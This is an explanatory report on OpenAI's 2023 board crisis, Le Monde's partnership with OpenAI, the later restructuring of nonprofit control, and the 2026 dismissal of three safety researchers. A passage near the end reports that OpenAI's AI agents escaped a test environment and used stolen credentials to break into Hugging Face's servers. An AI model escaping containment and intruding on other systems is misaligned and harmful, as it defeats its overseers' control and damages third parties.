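# Alexandre Piquard's coverage of OpenAI, Sam Altman and the November 2023 board crisis

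## Who is Alexandre Piquard, and what was OpenAI when the crisis began?

Alexandre Piquard is a journalist at the French daily Le Monde who has reported on OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Piquard has covered the board crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to his return within five days. Piquard has also reported on the questions this raised about nonprofit control and AI safety, and on OpenAI's later restructuring and commercial growth.

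This account was written without access to Piquard's articles on OpenAI or to any talks or interviews on the subject. It therefore describes what Piquard covered but not how, and relies on other sources for the events.

Le Monde first appeared in December 1944. It is the most widely read paid national daily in France and has had an English digital edition since 2022. In 1951 its journalists formed a society to protect the paper's editorial independence, and the society received a little over 28 percent of the shares. The paper now belongs to Groupe Le Monde, whose shareholders include a holding company in which the businessman Xavier Niel is prominent, and an "independence pole" held by employees, unions and associations. Since March 2024 Le Monde has also been a business partner of OpenAI, which is relevant to its coverage of the company.

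### Le Monde's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI announced its partnership with Le Monde on March 13, 2024, along with a similar one with Prisa Media, the Spanish publisher of El País, according to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI partners with Le Monde and Prisa Media* (2024). This was almost four months after Altman's dismissal.

OpenAI gained two uses of Le Monde's work. According to OpenAI's *Global news partnerships*, ChatGPT would show users selected summaries of Le Monde articles, with attribution and links to the originals, and the articles would also help train OpenAI's models. The difference matters to a publisher because a summary with a link can send readers to the newspaper's site, and OpenAI can stop showing it when a contract ends. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, and there is no simple way to remove one newspaper's contribution afterwards.

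Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, said in the same announcement that the deal would expand the paper's reach and bring reliable information to people who use AI, while "safeguarding our journalistic integrity and revenue streams in the process." Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Signs Licensing Agreement with European Media to Accelerate Data Acquisition*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, reported that the terms were confidential, so how much Le Monde receives is unknown. The newsroom also uses OpenAI's products. OpenAI, which sells these tools, has since said that Le Monde uses them to process news dispatches more efficiently and to enrich articles with relevant content, which is supposed to free journalists' time for podcasts, videos and newsletters. OpenAI was describing how the paper handles copy, and did not suggest that the tools decide what it reports about OpenAI.

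Le Monde's contract with OpenAI bears on how someone reads its articles about Sam Altman because a newspaper that earns money from a company has something to lose if the company takes offense. How much depends on the contract's share of the paper's income, which an outsider cannot work out without the price. Dreyfus put Le Monde's subscribers at more than 600,000 in 2024, so the paper had a large source of income that did not depend on OpenAI.

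The fee may not be the main source of leverage, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI rushes to create the next prisoner's dilemma for the news industry* argues that such deals give AI companies more influence over how news is distributed. In its view, if chatbots become the usual way of finding information, publishers without a major deal will become irrelevant, and AI companies could gain even more power over publishers than Google has. The title refers to a prisoner's dilemma because each publisher does better by making a deal whatever the others do, although all of them might have done better by holding out together. The argument depends on a forecast about how people will get their news, which did not seem far-fetched about a year later, when OpenAI announced a partnership with The Washington Post and said more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

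Le Monde was one of many publishers to sign with OpenAI. The German publisher Axel Springer and the Associated Press already had arrangements with the company, and by the time of the Washington Post agreement it had similar partnerships with more than 20 news publishers, covering over 160 outlets. These deals make the coverage harder to check, since a reader who compares Le Monde with another paper may well be comparing two OpenAI partners. A newspaper without a deal may also have a stake in the story. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles.

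Dreyfus describes independence, expertise and journalistic integrity in general terms, as commitments that Le Monde has kept through earlier changes in the media, including the move to digital publishing. The announcement contains no rule that restricts or protects the paper's journalists when they cover OpenAI. The older protections, such as the journalists' society, are more substantial than anything in the announcement because they give the staff their own standing against the management that signs contracts.

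None of this is evidence that the deal changed Piquard's reporting. Evidence would have to come from the articles, such as a shift in tone or choice of subject after March 2024, or silence on a damaging story that competitors carried. The dates help a little, because anything Le Monde printed during the crisis appeared before the partnership was public, though talks may have begun earlier. Its coverage of the later restructuring appeared when the paper was already a partner. If each article disclosed the partnership, readers could decide for themselves how much allowance to make for it.

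### How OpenAI was built

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn money but must spend it on its purpose, and its directors are responsible for that purpose rather than for returns to investors.

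The nonprofit structure suited OpenAI's mission but did not bring in enough money. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only around $130 million, and training large models takes far more computing power than that could buy. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a capped-profit subsidiary, whose investors could earn returns only up to a fixed limit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. So high a limit would not affect a moderately successful business, but it would matter if OpenAI built AGI and made enormous profits, which was the case it was designed for.

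By 2023 the organization had four main parts. The arrangement is easier to follow with control and ownership set side by side.

| Part of OpenAI | Who controlled it | Who owned it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | The nonprofit board | Nobody |
| A for-profit managing company | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| A holding company | The managing company | Mainly employees and investors |
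| OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company | The managing company | The holding company (majority) and Microsoft (minority) |

In an ordinary company, majority shareholders can choose the directors. At OpenAI, the holding company owned most of the capped-profit company but could not choose its directors, because the nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company through the managing company. OpenAI chose this design to keep investors from taking charge. It also warned them in writing that they might never see a return and would be wise to think of their investment as something like a donation.

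Microsoft was the largest of these investors. It had put in $1 billion in 2019, and Altman is credited with persuading its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to commit a further $10 billion in cash and computing credits. In return, Microsoft received a minority stake and a license to use OpenAI's technology, but no seat on the nonprofit board. The license did not cover AGI, and the board's six members would determine when OpenAI had reached that point, so they could in principle exclude OpenAI's most valuable technology from the license.

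### Who could dismiss whom

Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.

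Altman was both chief executive and a director, and the nonprofit board could remove him from both positions. The board chose the chief executive because it controlled everything beneath it. OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws also allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without prior warning or a formal meeting.

The board had six directors, so a majority was four, and neither the three insiders nor the three outsiders could act alone. If Altman and Brockman stood together, removing either of them required the votes of Sutskever and all three outsiders.

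The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Accounts of the crisis often say that these departures made Altman's removal possible. That is true for the four directors who remained besides Altman and Brockman, because they would have needed a fifth vote on a board of nine. But the departures also weakened the outside directors as a bloc. The six outsiders on the earlier board could have outvoted the company's executives on their own, but the three who remained needed an insider's vote.

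Sutskever was in an awkward position because, as a director, he could vote on whether to remove Altman, who was his boss and could change his responsibilities as chief scientist. Boards often include an executive or two, so many companies have this tension. It mattered more at OpenAI because the board was small and no majority could form against Altman and Brockman without Sutskever.

No one had the power over OpenAI's board that shareholders have over the directors of a listed company, and its members chose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, oversee charities and could go to court if directors misused charitable assets. That remedy is slow, and it gave neither official the right to replace a director over a decision that investors disliked.

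Formally, the nonprofit board could dismiss Altman, and a majority of the board could dismiss any of its members. Microsoft, the other investors and the staff could not dismiss any board member, yet almost all of the money came from people without that power. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2023 it had a valuation of about $80 billion and expected revenue of about $1 billion. Sales on that scale paid for some of the work, but continued growth depended on new capital and on Microsoft's computers.

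These backers had no votes, but they could withhold what OpenAI needed. Investors could decline to put in more money, Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's researchers, and the roughly 770 employees could leave. The company's main assets were its trained models and the people who knew how to build the next ones, so a mass departure would have left the directors in control of little. Many employees also had a direct financial interest in stability. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale had not yet closed when the board acted.

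## Why did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman, and why did he return?

The four directors who fired Altman had stopped believing what he told them, and he returned because almost the entire staff threatened to quit unless he was reinstated. The reason for his return was obvious within days, but the reason for the firing took much longer to come out because the board gave it in a single phrase and then said almost nothing more.

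### The five days

Around noon San Francisco time on Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman on a video call, with five to ten minutes' notice. OpenAI (2023) then announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process," that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Sutskever and all three outside directors had voted to dismiss him.

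The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Brockman's statement: "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did."

Investors spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's Satya Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was planning to rehire him.

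The directors looked elsewhere, but two technology executives reportedly turned them down. They also met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever later confirmed these talks in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the merger. On Sunday evening the board named Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.

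Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team there. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed it and publicly apologized.

The two sides reached a deal on November 21, and Altman was back by the next day. Altman and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, described the new arrangement in messages to the staff. Taylor would chair a board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay, and Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Altman did not get everything he wanted, since neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat and he had to accept an inquiry into what had happened. But he told employees that OpenAI had not lost any of them.

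### Safety, commerce and the Q* rumor

The board had accused Altman of a lack of candor without giving details, as Columbia Journalism Review pointed out, and others supplied the missing reasons. *Coup de tonnerre chez OpenAI*, published by the French technology newsletter Cafétech just after the firing, presents the board's complaint as the official version and several months of internal tension as the real cause.

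Someone may well have warned the board about a research project called Q*, but there is little reason to think that the warning decided Altman's firing. On November 22, reports based on sources inside OpenAI said that Q* could do mathematics at the level of grade-school students, and that the board had heard concerns about Altman's response to it shortly before the firing. This would explain why the board acted so suddenly, but *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Helen Toner has disputed the idea that a technical advance frightened the directors. Sutskever, the director best placed to judge a research result, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, so his doubts began before any discovery in the autumn of 2023.

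The theory that Altman was commercializing OpenAI too quickly has more evidence behind it. Altman had been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip venture, and had courted SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, over a hardware project with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Sutskever and his allies reportedly objected to the use of OpenAI's name for these plans. In October, Altman reduced Sutskever's role. In early November, Altman announced custom versions of ChatGPT at a developer conference, which the journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath described as the point when opposition to his strategy came to a head.

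These quarrels could explain why Sutskever acted when he did, but not his doubts, which were much older, and they do little to explain why D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner agreed with him. When Shear took the job, he said the board supported commercializing OpenAI's models. The directors would have had little reason to support this if they had just fired Altman for commercializing too much.

The role of safety concerns is harder to isolate. Early accounts often described a conflict of beliefs. Goudarzi (2023) was titled *A tale of two camps*, and The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called the departure "less a managerial dispute than a religious schism." If there were two camps, the central figures did not stay in them. Sutskever wrote the case against Altman, then signed the letter demanding a new board. Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him back. D'Angelo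 voted to fire him and later served on the board that oversaw him.

Shear also said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He had only just arrived and depended on what the directors told him. But he had no obvious motive to play the subject down, and Altman later praised Shear's dedication to AI safety. Toner made a similar point on X in 2023, in a post quoted by Xataka On: "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work."

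Yet Toner has also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Reuters reported that Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior did not serve any "grand goal," and that he counted building AGI safely as one. These statements are compatible with Shear's denial. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recalls that Toner, as a director, had the power to halt OpenAI's attempt to build AGI. Outside directors could use such a power sensibly only if the chief executive kept them informed. Once they stopped trusting Altman, they had a safety problem even if they did not object to any particular product.

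### The evidence about Altman's honesty

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

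Complaints from two executives in October 2023 prompted the board to act. Toner said, according to Gizmodo, that they told the board they could not trust Altman, showed it screenshots of what they called lying and manipulation, and said they did not believe he would change.

In the same month Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes a similar account by Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker, who cited a person familiar with the events.

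To expel Toner, Altman and Brockman needed the votes of two of the other three directors, so Altman had a reason to try to persuade them individually. Her removal would have left five members, and Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote to control the board, including the choice of new directors. The other directors therefore had reason to act soon if they were going to act. The firing was partly a struggle for control of the board, but Altman's truthfulness was still the issue, because the directors compared what he had told each of them.

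Witnesses later discussed much of this under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Sutskever confirmed that, at the board's request, he had written a document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had said in an earlier deposition that it was 52 pages long.

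Murati's testimony may be the most useful, because she had opposed the firing and wanted Altman to remain chief executive. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite," and that he was at times deceptive with her. At the same trial, Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, supported Toner's best-known example. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," though she was not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

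A month before this testimony, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, it drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and others, and on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz calling the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Amodei left OpenAI about three years before the firing, so his notes describe an earlier period than the directors' accounts do. He also runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

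Several other witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies, and Toner lost her board seat in the dispute. Toner said Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision, so their accounts are not independent of each other. But Sutskever also had a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI, because his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion when he testified.

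Altman rejected the accusation in court, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he also said that there had been "misunderstandings," that he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations, and that he "was not trying to deceive the board." He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal."

Altman's reply mainly concerns his intent, whereas the directors complained that they could not rely on what he told them. Toner said that he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, and that after years of this the four of them "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us." Both could be true, since a chief executive who shares too little and tells people what they want to hear can lose a board's trust without meaning to deceive it. But Sutskever and Toner alleged deliberate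 lying, and the trial did not settle whether they were right. The jury never reached the merits because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026).

### What the WilmerHale inquiry found

The inquiry that Altman accepted as a condition of his return ended in March 2024. The law firm WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors. It ruled out worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told customers, partners and investors.

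WilmerHale's best-known finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," means only that the board did not have to fire him, though people sometimes treat it as an acquittal. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, and that its November 17 statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. On that last finding, the directors really did object to Altman's lack of candor. Cafétech and many others had assumed that this was a polite cover for something else.

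WilmerHale was more critical of the process. The board had announced a "deliberative review process," but the firm found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever had spent a year privately considering his doubts, but that did not test the accusations the way hearing Altman's side would have.

Taylor and Summers, who chose WilmerHale and oversaw its inquiry, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, which is an obvious weakness of the inquiry. OpenAI released a summary but no full report, which disappointed many employees, according to The New Yorker. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of Toner's or Sutskever's examples the firm checked, or whether it thought Altman had lied.

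### Why the board gave way

Cafétech's *Putsch, menaces, exode... le week-end mouvementé d'OpenAI* calls the firing a putsch in its headline, and many English-language writers called it a coup. Both words suggest an illegal seizure of power, but the directors had used authority the bylaws gave them, and they never lost it in a vote. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors. They could have kept Shear in office and let the staff leave.

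If the staff had resigned, the board would have controlled a company with almost no employees. A threat to resign is usually weak, though, because employees who carry it out lose their salaries and can't be sure that colleagues will follow. Microsoft removed much of the first risk by showing that it was ready to take Altman's team, and the staff's letter removed the second. Once most of the staff had signed, those who hadn't risked being left at a company that was about to collapse, and about 97 percent eventually signed. The pending share sale gave many of them another reason to do so.

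Nadella testified that he had not demanded Altman's return and had only wanted to stabilize OpenAI, with plans to hire its staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement. Nadella's intentions may not have mattered much, since the offer of jobs strengthened the employees' position. Sutskever said he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know about Microsoft's plans at first. He later said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

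On this reading, the board never had much real power to dismiss Altman, because OpenAI's backers and staff could always overrule it. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in The Economist in May 2024, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives."

The rival explanation is that the directors had real power but used it badly. WilmerHale found that they had expected the firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They gave no advance notice to the people they depended on. Toner has defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected anything. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it no longer applied once Altman had been fired. The directors had Sutskever's document by then, but still gave the staff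 no example of what Altman had done. They may have feared a lawsuit, or wanted to protect employees who had complained in confidence. The staff heard a vague accusation from the board and much more from Altman's supporters.

Each side benefits from its own account. Toner and McCauley did not fail if no board could have succeeded, while the new board could fix the problem with better procedures if the old one was merely clumsy. In March 2024, the new board announced governance guidelines and a whistleblower hotline, and returned Altman to the board.

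Murati's position is the best evidence that preparation would have made a difference. She shared the directors' distrust, had discussed Altman's removal with Sutskever "for a long time," by his account, and was their choice to take over. Yet she had to press them for a fuller justification, and within two days she was working to bring Altman back because she was "concerned about the company completely blowing up." If the directors had won her over beforehand and given her reasons she could repeat to the staff, far fewer employees might have signed the letter. Even that may not have been enough, because the employees would still have had shares to sell and Microsoft could still have hired them.

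## What became of nonprofit control as OpenAI grew?

OpenAI's nonprofit still chooses the company's directors and can stop the release of a model on safety grounds, but it no longer manages the business and gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' cap. In December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI had proposed going further and ending nonprofit control altogether.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

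Under the 2024 plan, the capped-profit company would have become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The corporation would have run the business. The nonprofit, whose board had been able to dismiss Altman, would have become a wealthy minority shareholder and pursued charitable projects in health care, education and science.

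OpenAI argued that it needed the money. OpenAI (2024) said it had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but that major companies were by then investing hundreds of billions in AI. It said investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." Fortune reported that OpenAI also had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

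Former employees were among the first to object. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025, a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

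The signatories made good use of Altman's own words. In 2017 he said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." In May 2023 he told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and listed the safeguards: nonprofit control, directors with a duty to the mission, a mostly independent board, capped profits, and AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The signatories asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

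The dispute rested on a disagreement about what the mission requires. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which the signatories distinguished from building it. In its charter, a public statement of its principles, OpenAI says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. On that view, failing to raise enough money would hurt the business but not necessarily the charity. But according to the same charter, OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, and if the company fell behind, controlling it would give the nonprofit little influence over AGI.

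The signatories' point about enforcement is harder to answer, and it holds even if every director means well. The attorneys general can hold a charity to its purpose, but in an ordinary public benefit corporation only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and purpose, and they have a financial reason to want more profit.

### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) stated the officials' role more bluntly, describing the change as coming after their "engagement and prompting."

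The company would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would still get ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the new plan took him "only partway toward his goal."

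In March 2026 OpenAI closed a funding round that valued it at $852 billion, with the nonprofit still appointing the directors. This weakens the original argument for ending nonprofit control. The need for capital may have justified removing the profit cap, but investors evidently did not need the nonprofit to give up control. They did, however, get weaker nonprofit control than existed in 2023.

### Who owns OpenAI now

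The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the new structure with the old one and the abandoned plan, and the table summarizes the comparison.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
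| Who manages the business | The nonprofit | The public benefit corporation | The public benefit corporation, whose directors the Foundation appoints |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not stated | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |
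| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers and its power over directors |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and investors and current and former employees held 47 percent. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. By 2026 the Foundation held 22.5 percent, Microsoft 23.3 percent, and employees and other investors 54.2 percent.

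OpenAI probably sold new shares, which would leave each existing holder with a smaller percentage of the company. The Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages both fell by about 14 percent of their former size, as they would if neither had sold any shares and the new ones made up about 14 percent of the enlarged company. The other holders' 47 percent would have shrunk to about 41, and adding the new shares would bring that to roughly 54. The Foundation's stake still rose in value, to about $192 billion (22.5 percent of $852 billion).

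Whether the Foundation got a good price for its old rights depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If it is merely a very profitable company, 26 percent is far better than 2 percent. If AGI brings in enormous profits, the old claim to everything above the cap could have been worth much more. A warrant is supposed to make up some of the difference by giving the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would put the company's value above $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain also worried that the warrant could tempt the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needed caution.

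### How a minority owner controls the board

The Foundation can control the board with less than a quarter of the company because it holds special shares called Class N stock. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), these shares carry the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a right to remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, change its mission, sell its main assets or, except in acquisitions, create other shares that can vote in director elections. New investors therefore reduce the Foundation's percentage without gaining the right to appoint directors.

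Not For Private Gain pointed out a gap in this protection. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, it would now take about 86 percent of the other shareholders' votes, down from about 90 percent at closing. They cannot reach that without Microsoft, and the Foundation would choose the replacement. The risk is small, but it grows slightly each time OpenAI sells new shares.

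The Foundation's powers over safety are more direct. On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

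The weak point of these powers is that the directors who exercise them are mostly supervising themselves. When the restructuring closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, Altman among them. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year, but in April 2026 Kolter was still the only Foundation director not on it.

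The directors' duties have changed too. In 2023 they answered only to the charity. Most of them now also serve a company with shareholders, whose interests they must ignore only on safety and security matters. WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal was about trust, not product safety. If OpenAI Group's directors had the same complaint today, they could be expected to weigh what a dismissal would cost investors, unless they treated a chief executive's candor as a safety matter. Toner's experience makes a good case for treating it as one, but the agreement does not settle whether they should.

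Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is a counterexample, but a weak one, since it was reversed after five days. Not For Private Gain considered the outcome of the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. It said much would depend on whether the safety committee had full-time staff and outside experts, since part-time directors could not oversee a company of thousands on their own.

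### Musk's attempt to undo the restructuring

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $44 million in its early years, asked a court to reverse the restructuring. In April 2026 he also asked it to remove Altman from the board and to direct any damages to OpenAI's charity. On May 18 the jury found that he had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims.

OpenAI won, but the jury did not decide whether the company had abandoned its mission. The restructuring stayed in place, so the attorneys general remain the officials best placed to enforce the Foundation's duties.

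### Commercial growth and the share listing

OpenAI had about 770 employees when the board dismissed Altman and about 4,500 by 2026. It also expanded abroad, announcing a Paris office in October 2024. In late November 2026, The Wall Street Journal put its annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) at about $50 billion. But in the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

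In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidentially to go public. franceinfo's *IA : le fondateur de ChatGPT, OpenAI, annonce qu'il a déposé son projet* (2026) reported that OpenAI did so to get ahead of leaks, a week after its rival Anthropic announced its own filing. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's accounts before the public sees them. In September Altman said the listing would not happen until 2027.

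The losses matter for nonprofit control because OpenAI still depends on outside money, as it did in 2023. Class N stock protects the Foundation from being outvoted, but it cannot stop staff from leaving for a company like Microsoft, the threat that defeated the 2023 board. A listing might add to the pressure, since employees and investors could see every day from a falling share price how much an unpopular decision was costing them.

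### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute followed a serious security failure. In July OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

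OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust," after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not say what information the researchers had mishandled. OpenAI called the investigation "thorough," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

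The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests." In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking to the press. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

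The two accounts overlap more than they appear to. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. The main factual question is whether the policies were as clear as OpenAI says. OpenAI could answer it by describing what the three shared and which rule they broke, but it gave the public little more detail than the 2023 board did when it accused Altman of a lack of candor. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo.

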